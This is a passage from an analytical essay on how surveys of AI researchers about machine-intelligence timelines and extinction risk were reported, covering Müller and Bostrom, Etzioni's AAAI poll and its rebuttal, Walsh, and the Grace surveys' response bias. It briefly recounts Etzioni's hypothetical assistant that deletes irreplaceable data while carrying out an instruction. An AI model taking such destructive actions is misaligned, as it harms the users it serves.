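The Epoch Times also changed what the 18% referred to. Müller and Bostrom had asked about the impact of HLMI, but the article presented the answers as being about superintelligence. Someone who read only the paper's abstract would naturally make the same connection, because Müller and Bostrom wrote there that systems would move on to superintelligence and that experts saw a one in three chance that "this development" would turn out badly.

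On the Future of Life Institute's website, Haas (2015), in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, introduced a talk that Bostrom gave at the TED conference that year. According to Haas, Bostrom posited from his polls of researchers that "we will hit ASI by 2040 or 2050", ASI being artificial superintelligence. Those are the survey's median dates for an even chance of HLMI, a machine that can do most jobs. Haas turned an even chance into a prediction and left out the interval between HLMI and a machine that far surpasses everybody. Neither error can be blamed on the survey's abstract. Urban, working from the same survey, had added 20 years for that interval.

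A correct sentence would still have worked as an introduction to the talk. Haas wanted to say that a dramatic change might be coming, and an even chance of human-level machines by mid-century is enough to support that.

### A mixed sample becomes "leading AI scientists"

Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* compressed the survey further. In reply to the question whether it was too early to worry, he wrote that leading AI scientists expected human-level AI on average "as early as 2040", with above-human-level AI "following shortly after". But 2040 was the median of a pool in which conference participants supplied 68% of the responses. The group that best deserved the name of leading AI scientists gave 2050. Here is a sentence that describes them:

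Müller and Bostrom surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers in 2013, and 29 replied. Their median estimates were a 50% chance that machines could do most human jobs by 2050 and a 50% chance that far more capable machines would follow within 30 years.

It is clumsier but answers the question. In 2016, an even chance by 2050 was reason not to dismiss the subject as a far-future problem.

Losing "shortly after" weakens Alexander's argument more. He next warned of a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human level to far above it in days or weeks. He also described a slow takeoff, in which AI needs fifty years to get from an average person's intelligence to Einstein's, and conceded that planning now would then have little point. His case for planning therefore depended on a fast transition, but the most cited researchers gave superintelligence within two years of HLMI a median probability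 of only 5%. They might all have been wrong, and Alexander had other arguments for a fast takeoff. He argued that people could move a human-level AI to a much more powerful computer, and that the AI could then improve itself. But his wording wrongly suggested that the survey also supported a fast takeoff.

Müller and Bostrom had encouraged the flattering label by referring in their abstract to the probability that "the best experts" assign to HLMI. The practice continued after their 2012–13 survey. Alexander wrote in *Through a Glass Darkly*, a later essay on the 2016 survey, that Grace had emailed "the world's leading AI scientists". She had emailed 1,634 people who published at either of two conferences in a single year, which is an achievement but does not make someone a leader of the field.

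### Dates as evidence of worry

In his 2015 post, Alexander gave the dates and the 75% figure, then concluded that most AI researchers saw a good chance of "something we'll have to worry about within a generation or two". None of the figures he cited measured how worried researchers were. A researcher who expected superintelligence to cure every disease could have given the same dates as one who expected it to kill everybody.

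Alexander left out a more relevant question from Müller and Bostrom's survey, about good and bad outcomes. The most cited authors surveyed gave the two bad outcomes a combined mean probability of 21%. That figure would have supported his conclusion much better than any date, and it came from the respondents a sceptic would find hardest to dismiss.

He warned readers about sampling bias, which few writers who cited the survey in 2015 mentioned, and pointed to the surveyors' attempts to control for it. His reassurance was weaker than it sounded, because those attempts had produced only three extra replies.

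In a June 2017 Slate Star Codex post reviewing the 2016 survey, Alexander separated two questions that his post two years earlier had blurred together, when AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. He pointed out that someone could expect AI very soon and think it perfectly safe, or expect it much later and want preparations to start now. He complained that popular accounts often conflated timing with risk.

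### Alexander's review of the 2016 survey

Of these essays, Alexander's review handles conflicting answers most carefully. Alexander reported that researchers gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2062, but he immediately called that date a bit misleading, because researchers who considered the automation of every occupation gave it an even chance by 2139. (He counted from 2017, so both dates are a year later than in Grace's paper.) He concluded that it was hard to argue that AI experts had a strong opinion on the matter.

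Alexander also noticed how much the respondents differed. Some were practically certain of strong AI by 2035, while others gave it no more than a 20% chance by 2100. He used this to answer people who told him that no serious researcher saw any chance of human-level AI before 2050. The survey works very well for this purpose, because a few dozen counterexamples are enough even if the sample is unrepresentative. At the end he disclosed that the survey's lead author was his girlfriend.

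Alexander got two of the figures wrong. He reported a 20% chance of full automation by 2037, but the survey's figure was a 10% chance in 20 years. He also put the probability of a neutral outcome from HLMI at 40%, but Grace and her colleagues reported 20%. With his figure, the five outcomes add up to 100%, as means would, but the published numbers were medians and add up to 80%. Alexander thought the results looked much like those from the most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey, who gave a neutral outcome a mean probability of 19%. The correct figure would have made the two sets of results more alike, though he was comparing medians with means.

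The more serious trouble is in a calculation near the middle of the review. Alexander combined three claims:

- 50% of experts saw at least a 10% chance of above-human-level AI within ten years.
- 40% thought it more likely than not that an intelligence explosion would follow.
- 70% thought Stuart Russell had a good point about machines with the wrong goals.

He multiplied the three shares to estimate that 14% of experts believed AI might arrive soon and be superintelligent and hostile. He contrasted this with the 5% who ranked Russell's problem among the most important in the field.

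Alexander admitted that he didn't have the individual answers and was naively multiplying the percentages. The product is right only if the three opinions are independent of one another. Depending on how much they overlapped, the share of experts who held all three could be anywhere from zero to 40%.

The shares are also doubtful. The 50% again treats a probability as a share of researchers, because the 10% chance came from the averaged curves, which a minority with very early dates can pull forward. It also comes from the HLMI question alone, although Alexander had just shown that the other wording gave much later dates. He relied on a single question for the intelligence explosion too. The 40% is his estimate from the question of whether the argument for an explosion was broadly correct. Researchers asked about the event itself, in which machines become vastly better than people within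 two years of HLMI, gave it a median chance of 10%. Alexander noted this mismatch later in the review but could not explain it.

The 70% figure is real, but it is the share of respondents who thought Russell's argument pointed at an important problem. It would exclude someone who accepted every step of the argument but thought the problem unimportant.

His conclusion does not depend on the 14%. He wanted to show that researchers accepted much of the argument for concern but were not concerned themselves, and simple counts of the survey responses show this. In the survey, 70% called Russell's problem at least moderately important, but about 8% thought it more valuable to work on now than other problems in the field.

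Alexander was also justified in writing that people who say real AI researchers don't believe in safety research are "now just empirically wrong". He calculated that 47% wanted society to give it more priority, and noted that this was not a majority. His claim is true of safety research as the survey broadly defined it, though perhaps not of everything his readers had in mind.

### Why the researchers did not panic

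A month later the blogger Peter McCluskey took up the same tension in Bayesian Investor's *Why Don't AI Researchers Panic?* (2017). He wrote that researchers expected AI to create a 5% chance of extremely bad consequences, yet were divided over whether this made it an important problem to work on. He then offered several explanations and guessed how much of the puzzle some of them accounted for:

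- Some respondents may have pictured something much milder than extinction, such as the loss of their own jobs. He thought this might explain 10–20% of the puzzle.
- They may have expected the risks to be easier to handle later, once people understood AI better. He gave this 30–60%.
- They may have seen that their colleagues were calm and assumed that somebody had a good reason. McCluskey thought this less likely than it used to be, because leading researchers had recently expressed more doubt.
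- They may have judged the personal cost too high. If a researcher has a 0.01% chance of averting a 5% risk of extinction, and a 50% chance of losing his job by trying, he has to value humanity 100,000 times as much as the job.
- They may have thought the danger too distant to care about, as people tend to with anything more than a decade or two away.

McCluskey also considered whether researchers found the problem easy. Only 26% of the survey's respondents had called it easier than other problems in the field, so he doubted that this could be the main reason.

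The 5% figure was the median answer, but his wording, "Researchers expect a 5% chance," makes it sound like a view the researchers shared. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which attacked a later edition of the survey, reported the equivalent figure more exactly than many of the survey's admirers did, stating that half the respondents gave a probability of 5 percent or more.

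With that wording, the answers may be less puzzling. Suppose four researchers out of ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 1%, two put it at 5% and four at 20%. The median is 5%. If the four who said 20% call the problem important and the four who said 1% do not, the group is as divided as the one McCluskey described, but nobody has contradicted himself. Grace and her colleagues did not publish the answers in a form that would show whether this happened. It also would not explain why so few respondents thought work on the problem more valuable than other work, a result that fits well with McCluskey's guess that they expected the work to be easier later. But he and Alexander were both trying to explain why a typical researcher saw a real danger and was unconcerned, and the published totals don't establish how many such researchers there were.

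## The 2016 poll of AAAI Fellows and the reply to it

In 2016 the sceptics gained their own survey when Oren Etzioni, one of the four researchers Ramez Naam had quoted the year before, polled Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society. He published the results that September in MIT Technology Review under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He had asked the Fellows when superintelligence would arrive, but not whether it would be dangerous.

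Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, who had answered the poll, replied in the same magazine by early November with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that Etzioni had misread his own results, which were consistent with the survey he was attacking.

### One question to 193 Fellows

AAAI makes people Fellows for significant contributions to AI, usually sustained over at least ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI sent 193 of them an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf in March 2016. The single question began with Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area, from science to dealing with people, and ended with "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows (41%) answered.

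| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

The respondents were eminent and included Geoff Hinton, Ed Feigenbaum, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig (Walsh, 2017, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*).

Etzioni complained that the "main source of data on the advent of human-level intelligence" in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was surveys of AI researchers. Walsh similarly objected that few respondents to the Müller–Bostrom survey were leading experts, and that the largest group, from a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), might lean towards early dates. Both suspected that other AI experts would be more cautious.

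The suspicion was reasonable, since the AGI group's answers made the pooled date almost a decade earlier. But Etzioni changed the question as well as the sample. He asked about superintelligence instead of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and he offered four answers to choose from instead of asking for a year at each of three probabilities. If his results had differed from Müller and Bostrom's, he could not have told which change was responsible.

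### From a date to a threat

Etzioni described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". By that standard, the 92.5% of respondents who chose "more than 25 years" or "never" placed superintelligence beyond the horizon.

His headline is a fair inference from the answers of the 20 Fellows who said "never", because a machine that will never exist can't threaten anyone. For the 54 who said more than 25 years, the headline follows only if a danger that far away is not a danger. That answer also had no upper limit, so it covered both the Fellow who commented that superintelligence was "Way, way, way more than 25 years" off, probably centuries, and anyone who expected it in 2042.

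Later accounts of the poll repeated Etzioni's conclusion without his reasoning. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* answered its own title with "Not much", and reported that 92% of respondents thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon, as if the Fellows had chosen that phrase. It also reprinted an anonymous Fellow's description of Bostrom as the "Donald Trump" of AI.

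MIT Technology Review later softened the headline. When AI Impacts consulted the article in November 2019, it was titled "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think", which still attributes to the experts an opinion about the threat from AI.

### Dafoe and Russell's objections

According to the article's subtitle, "few believe AI is a threat to humanity". Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about this, whereas Müller and Bostrom had in their survey. They added that more than half of the most cited authors who answered it saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

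Dafoe and Russell's "more than half" is the figure closest to the subject of Etzioni's headline, and unlike many writers who cited the survey, they correctly reported it as a share of respondents. But they introduced it by saying that Bostrom had surveyed the top 100 researchers, without mentioning that only 29 replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. The figure also combines existential catastrophe with outcomes that are merely bad on balance.

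An earlier poll had also included a question about danger. Müller and Bostrom describe a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973. Of those who answered a question about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

Dafoe and Russell's second objection was that Bostrom's argument does not depend on an early date. Bostrom wrote in his book that no part of its argument assumed a big breakthrough was close, and he thought the surveys gave too little weight to late arrival. Luke Muehlhauser had made the same point two years earlier in his World Economic Forum article, calling it a misconception that the case for concern assumes either early arrival or exponential progress. Russell, one of the best-known worried researchers,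 had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, and Etzioni had in effect counted that answer as evidence that researchers were not worried.

They compared Etzioni's reasoning with ignoring climate change because its worst effects are decades away. The comparison counters the claim that distant dangers don't count, but it is weaker against Andrew Ng's claim that nothing useful could be done yet, since people already know how to cut emissions. Their closest answer to Ng comes near the end of the reply, where they note that in 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, clearly stated the problem of giving a machine the right objectives, and that it was still unsolved. After 56 years without a solution, it would be unwise to leave the problem until the last 25 years before superintelligence.

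Etzioni had also complained that people who make gloomy predictions about AI overlook its benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell replied that nuclear engineers who study meltdowns are not overlooking the benefits of cheap electricity. They added that Bostrom expected enormous benefits if people succeeded in controlling AI.

Dafoe and his co-author suggested that Etzioni could equally have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". They were mocking his headline, but theirs has a similar fault. The poll did not let Fellows answer "I don't know" or give a probability, so someone who thought superintelligence only 60% likely ever to exist would probably have picked a date. The title of the reply also appears in two versions. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre, announced it as "Yes, We Are Worried".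 AI Impacts recorded it in 2019 as "Yes, the Experts Are Worried", which extends the claim from the two authors to the field. The institute's announcement also identified Dafoe as one of its research associates, which the author's note in the magazine did not mention.

### Etzioni's response

Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016, and the magazine printed his response below the reply. He apologised for quoting the comparison with Trump and said that Bostrom had accepted a private apology. He thought he and his critics agreed that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He described his article as offering "unique data on this topic".

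He did not defend the 25-year horizon or explain how a question about dates could provide data on risk. He wrote only that they disagreed on many details and that "time will tell".

Later that month, at TEDxSeattle, he said that doomsday headlines distracted people from real concerns such as job losses (GeekWire, 2016). In January 2017 he called for "a dose of realism" in a quotation on the website of the Allen Institute for AI, which he ran. He placed the futurist Ray Kurzweil at the optimistic extreme and Bostrom among the very afraid.

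Etzioni's later views were closer to Russell's than the exchange suggests. In a lecture that October, *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, Etzioni (2017) imagined telling a digital assistant to reduce the use of his hard drive. It deletes a dataset that took years to assemble, then every copy of a funding proposal. The assistant does great harm by obeying him, which is almost exactly Russell's warning about getting what you ask for. Etzioni drew a different lesson, that machines lack common sense and that it is very hard to tell a computer what counts as harm. He still argued that intelligence does not bring autonomy, but he also wanted an "impregnable" off switch on every AI system, which suggests he thought the technology could get out of hand.

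### What Müller and Bostrom's respondents would have ticked

In Etzioni's March 2016 poll, "more than 25 years" meant after March 2041. The most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a median date of 2050 for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Superintelligence could not come before HLMI, because a machine that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every field can also do most jobs as well as a typical person. So the median member of that group would also have chosen "more than 25 years" for superintelligence.

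A rough calculation shows how little doubt there is about this. The group's medians were a 10% chance of HLMI by 2024 and 50% by 2050. A straight line between them gives about 36% by 2041. Superintelligence would then need time to follow, and the group gave that a 5% chance within two years of HLMI and 50% within thirty. If those chances also rise steadily, someone who held all four median views would give superintelligence roughly an 8% chance by 2041. (The resemblance to the 7.5% of Fellows who chose 10–25 years is a coincidence, because one figure is a probability and the other is a share of people.)

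The same method gives about 22% for the AGI group, whose enthusiasm had made Etzioni and Walsh suspicious. Its median member would also have chosen "more than 25 years". Etzioni's answer options were therefore too broad to detect the bias he was looking for, because most people in both groups could have given the same answer even if AGI researchers and AAAI Fellows disagreed by decades.

This supports Dafoe and Russell in calling the two surveys "entirely consistent", but consistency is easy to achieve when one answer covers every date from 2041 onward. Walsh, more cautiously, thought the results looked similar if Etzioni's question meant the same as Müller and Bostrom's question about a 90% chance of HLMI, but he considered Etzioni's question too ambiguous, and its answers too coarse, to support many conclusions.

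Walsh ran a better test in January and February 2017. He kept Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI and surveyed 200 authors from two leading AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and more than 500 readers of the news website The Conversation.

| Median date for HLMI | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
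| Readers | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |
| Müller and Bostrom, all responses | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Walsh's AI experts predicted a 50% chance of human-level AI 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's pooled respondents did. The pooled respondents' date was closer to the one given by the general readers Walsh surveyed. This is much better evidence for Etzioni's complaint about Müller and Bostrom's sample than Etzioni's own poll is.

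It isn't conclusive, because Walsh changed more than the sample. He asked his respondents whether 70 occupations were at risk of automation before he asked them about HLMI. Katja Grace and her colleagues found much later dates when they asked about occupations first. Walsh also offered fixed dates up to 2100, followed by "after 2100" and "never", so the experts' 90% dates depend on a year he must have assumed for "after 2100" but did not state.

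### The Fellows who answered "never"

The 25% who said "never" are the strongest sign of a real conflict between the polls. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, only 4.1% of respondents said the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%. An earlier poll had found a far larger share of outright disbelievers than either of these.

That poll took place at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College on 13–15 July 2006. According to *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Moor, 2006), the organisers wanted to celebrate the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, assess progress since then and consider where AI should go next. Participants voted with wireless devices on dozens of multiple-choice questions. Müller and Bostrom published the answers to three of them, and the table compares those answers with the later surveys.

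| Poll | What would have to happen | Answers | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | Machines simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence | 123 | 41% |
| AI@50, 2006 | People understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate thought | 89 | 21% |
| AI@50, 2006 | People understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate thought | 110 | 14% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | HLMI reaches a 10% chance | 170 | 1.2% |
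| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | HLMI reaches a 50% chance | 170 | 4.1% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | HLMI reaches a 90% chance | 170 | 16.5% |
| Etzioni, 2016 | Superintelligence | 80 | 25% |

In a 2013 article for MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Muehlhauser gave two reasons to discount the 41%. Many of the voters were college students, and some may have taken "every aspect" of intelligence to include consciousness, which many people doubt a machine could have. He suspected that far fewer would have said "never" if asked about machines replacing people in almost all jobs. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* repeats both cautions and calls the poll "seemingly informal".

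Müller and Bostrom's 4.1% seems to confirm his guess, since their definition was about jobs. Some evidence within the polls also suggests that the question affected how many people said "never". At AI@50, 50 of 123 voters said "never" about simulating every aspect of intelligence, but only 15 of 110 said it about understanding the brain's architecture. The 15 would become only 28 if all 13 people missing from the second vote had said "never". In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the share answering "never" rose from 1.2% to 16.5% as the required probability increased, though the respondents and the definition stayed the same. Etzioni's poll stated no probability, so a Fellow who wanted to be nearly sure before naming a date might have ticked "never" while thinking superintelligence quite likely.

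But the polls that produced the 41% and 4.1% figures had different respondents as well as different questions. AI@50 brought together veterans of the 1956 project, other prominent researchers and graduate students. Many of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had chosen to attend meetings about AGI, and people who do that rarely think AGI is impossible. Etzioni polled senior researchers, many of whom had spent their careers on narrower problems, and his question set the highest standard of the three for what a machine must do. Either his choice of respondents or his higher standard could have raised his figure.

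Müller and Bostrom did not publish the "never" answers by group. If all seven people who said "never" to an even chance of HLMI had been among the 29 most cited authors, the share in that group would have been 24%, almost the same as among the Fellows. That is unlikely, because some of the survey's open doubters were philosophers from another group, but the published figures don't rule it out. They therefore can't establish even that eminent researchers answered the two questions differently. Measuring the effect of the wording would require putting each question to a random half of the same group, as Grace and her colleagues did with their questions about tasks and occupations.

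## How well the survey respondents represented AI researchers

Etzioni and Walsh both objected that Müller and Bostrom had asked the wrong people. Anyone can raise the same objection to any of these surveys, including Etzioni's and Walsh's. The surveyors may have invited a group whose views differ from those of AI researchers in general, and the people who replied may differ from those who ignored the invitation. In the surveys Katja Grace led, the response rate fell from 22% in 2016 to 15% in 2023.

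### Whom the surveyors invited

In an essay, "AI researchers" could mean the field's most eminent scientists, everyone who publishes on AI, or everyone who builds it. The most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey and the Fellows in Etzioni's belong to the first group. The conference attendees in Müller and Bostrom's survey don't represent any of the three groups well.

Conference authors are a good sample of people who publish on machine learning, but they are not a select group of leading experts. The survey gives a doctoral student who was fourth author on a single paper the same weight as Stuart Russell. Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years. Conference author lists also leave out people who build AI systems at companies and publish nothing.

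Two other surveys covered similar people. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) surveyed authors at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML in late 2019. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe had also worked on the 2016 survey, so the two teams were not fully independent. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed a much smaller group, most of whom he also found through NeurIPS papers.

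| Survey | Whom the surveyors invited | Invited | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Conference participants, Greek AI researchers, most cited authors | 549 | 170 | 31% |
| Etzioni, 2016 | AAAI Fellows | 193 | 80 | 41% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Authors at NIPS and ICML | 1,634 | 352 | 22% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
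| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | A random half of authors at NeurIPS and ICML | About 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Authors at six venues | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| Field, 2025 | Mostly NeurIPS authors | 1,090 | 111 | 10% |

The expansion to six venues in 2023 tested whether the choice of conference mattered. Authors who had published at NeurIPS or ICML made up 58% of respondents, and the date by which they expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was within about three months of the other respondents' date. But all six venues mainly publish technical work. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that Grace's team had still left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. The comparison doesn't address her complaint because it included nobody from those conferences.

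### What a low response rate allows

Suppose 22% of the people invited answer a survey, and half of them want society to give AI safety research more priority. Those supporters are 11% of everyone invited. The other 78% said nothing. If none of them agree, support in the whole group is 11%, and if all of them agree, it is 89%. In general, if a share *r* of those invited respond, and a share *p* of the respondents hold some view, then the true share *P* satisfies:

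*r* × *p* ≤ *P* ≤ *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*)

Inviting more people reduces the error that comes from chance, but the gap between the two limits is always 1 − *r*. In 2023, 70% of Grace's respondents wanted more priority for safety research. With a response rate of 15%, the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 11% to 95%. That range is wider than in 2016, although nearly eight times as many people answered. The range is narrower for Etzioni's poll than for any of Grace's surveys, since the share of all the Fellows he polled who would have said "never" must lie between 10% and 69%.

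Nobody has reason to think that the truth is at either limit, but a smaller difference between respondents and nonrespondents could still change a published result. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance that HLMI would have an extremely bad outcome, so the median was 5%. For the median of everyone invited to be that high, about 49% of nonrespondents would have to give at least 5% too. If only 45% would, the true median is lower. A gap of ten or so percentage points between the two groups is therefore enough to change the survey's best-known number, though it might only change it to 3% or 4%.

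### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

Surveyors can't ask silent people for their opinions, but they can look up who those people are. In 2023, Grace and colleagues took random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not, and searched public sources for their gender, region, citations, workplace and the year they began their doctorates. They found several differences:

- People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
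- Women were 66% as common, though they were only about one in ten of either group.
- Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited.
- People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average.

Under-representing some groups would bias the results only if those groups held different opinions, and mostly they did not. The median probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% in both industry and academia. Of respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, so having too few of them would have made the results slightly less pessimistic. The only sign that more experienced researchers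 were less worried is that 48% of respondents with 20 or more years in their field gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2019. Their respondents had lower h-indexes (a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often that work is cited) and were more likely to work in academia than non-respondents. In both surveys, then, busy, successful researchers and people at companies answered less often. Zhang and colleagues saw no "concerning levels of response bias" in theirs.

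Both comparisons are seriously limited because they can detect a bias in opinion only if it correlates with a characteristic that the surveyors looked up. Suppose two professors have the same career, citations and nationality, but the one who worries about AI fills in the form and the one who thinks the subject is silly deletes the email. Comparing their public records would show no difference, even if this happened with thousands of pairs.

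Zhang's team also produced evidence, apparently without meaning to, on whether people who answer surveys differ from those who don't. The team wrote again to all 352 people who had answered Grace's survey in 2016. Of these, 84 replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. Unusually, the earlier opinions of those who didn't reply were also on record. In 2016, the 49 had given an even-chance date of 2062, against 2058 for all the respondents. If people who expected AI early were more willing to answer, the 49 should have given earlier dates, but theirs were slightly later. However, 49 people is a small sample, all 352 had been willing to answer at least once, and the comparison doesn't cover views on danger.

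### What the invitations revealed

People can select themselves by opinion only if they know what a survey is about. Müller and Bostrom told the most cited authors that the results would go into a book on the dangers of superintelligence. Grace's 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. But it named some of the team and their affiliations, including Oxford and AI Impacts, and linked to their earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could have found out more.

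The affiliations might have attracted people who already worried about AI. According to AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace tried different combinations of logos in the 2022 invitation email, including those of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Every combination produced an initial response rate of 8–9%, before reminders raised the total to about 17%. She admitted that this was not a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the email. Similar response rates also don't prove that the same kinds of people responded, since a logo could attract some worried researchers and put off as many sceptics.

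Paying respondents is a better remedy, because it gives people a reason to answer that is unrelated to their views. In 2023 the team offered $50 to one small pilot group and nothing to another. The group offered money responded at a much higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The survey took a median of about 16 minutes, so $50 was generous pay for a student but probably little incentive for a senior scientist at a large company, which may help explain who didn't respond.

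### The critics and Grace's reply

Scientific American collected the main complaints about the AI Impacts survey in early 2024, after news outlets reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of human extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, had declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam had taken part and regretted it, because the questions asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The magazine also noted that AI Impacts had received money from organisations connected with effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity.

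Dietterich's name was among the first on the 2015 open letter, so he evidently did not think AI safety was nonsense. Like Hubert Dreyfus in 2012, he declined to take part because he objected to the survey, which is how non-response bias arises.

In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace replied to the methodological complaints, most convincingly to the complaint that few people had answered the questions about extinction. Each respondent saw only one version of the direct question, but in 2023, 95% answered one of the versions, and 97% answered the separate question about good and bad outcomes. Assigning the versions at random makes the results less precise but doesn't favour any opinion. Precision was a problem in 2022, when the two versions had 149 and 162 answers.

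She also denied that sceptics had dropped out partway through. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and she calculated that the medians would still be 5% even if the missing people were the least worried. This is correct for 2023, but in 2022 only 73% finished, and 559 of the 738 respondents answered the question about good and bad outcomes. If the other 179 were all less worried than the rest, the true median would be about a third of the way up the published answers, ranked from least to most worried. There is no evidence that they were, but her argument for 2023 does not apply to the 2022 survey.

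Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 492, presumably including Dietterich, left without answering anything. They could see only the first three pages, and human extinction came up on the third. Grace considered the possible bias small. Even if we assume, very pessimistically, that all 492 would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, including them would reduce the share who gave at least 5% from 58% to 49% and lower the median only to just under 5%.

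Her reply on the response rate is weaker. She wrote that 15% was typical or even high for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys had found a median rate of 26% but suggested that about 10% was normal for surveys sent to over 20,000 people. She also mentioned a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and others, which had 53% more respondents and a response rate of 4%. These comparisons show that her team did its job well, but the views of the 85% who didn't respond are still unknown, and low response rates in other surveys don't narrow the range of possible true values.

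Researchers who avoided the survey because of their opinions probably had little effect on the results. In the 2024 survey, Grace gave people who declined a link where they could say why. Only 12 replied, out of tens of thousands, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. From this she guessed that perhaps 10% of non-respondents avoided the survey because of their opinions, though she doubted it was that many. She claimed that even 10% would have little effect, and a calculation using the 2023 results supports this. If a tenth of non-respondents avoided that survey because they thought the danger negligible, and everyone else decided at random whether to respond, the true share of researchers who gave at least 5% would be about 53% instead of 58%, and the median would not change.

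Grace's best argument addresses the opposite suspicion, that people worried about AI were especially likely to respond to the survey. Only 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought "a little" or "very little" about them gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as respondents overall. People who have thought so little about a danger are unlikely to have answered a survey because of it, so campaigners did not produce the 5% figure. But the argument also weakens the figure as expert opinion, because it shows that people with no particular knowledge of the question would have given the same answer.

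The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and Open Philanthropy also supported Zhang's. Grace wrote that money for such surveys was easy to find, so she had no need to please anyone, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias if she meant to introduce it. This is a reasonable answer to an accusation of dishonesty, but critics such as Dietterich objected to the choice of subject. Organisations that worry about extinction are more likely to pay for surveys that ask about it, and honest analysis does not change what respondents were asked to think about.

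The complaint about framing is only partly right. Dietterich objected that some questions told respondents to assume that HLMI would be built, but the direct questions about extinction did not, and their medians were 5% or 10%. The team also asked half of the respondents about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before mentioning extinction. But van Erven was right that the questions named no mechanism, or only the general one of losing control. Grace herself conceded that it is unclear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction and how much to other disasters. Some respondents wrote in that they had other outcomes in mind.

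She accepted that non-response bias is hard to eliminate and suggested paying some people much more than $50 to see whether their answers differed. If $500 persuaded half of a random group of 200 researchers to respond, and they gave the same answers as the usual 15%, there would be much less reason to worry that non-respondents hold different views.

### Levels of concern after 2016

The popular essays of 2014–2019 had to rely on two surveys. Later surveys can show whether those two gave a misleading impression. The probabilities in the table are for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from HLMI.

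| Survey | Median | Mean | Want more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 5% | Not published | 48% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2% | 7% | 68% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 5% | 14% | 68% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 5% | 9% | 70% |

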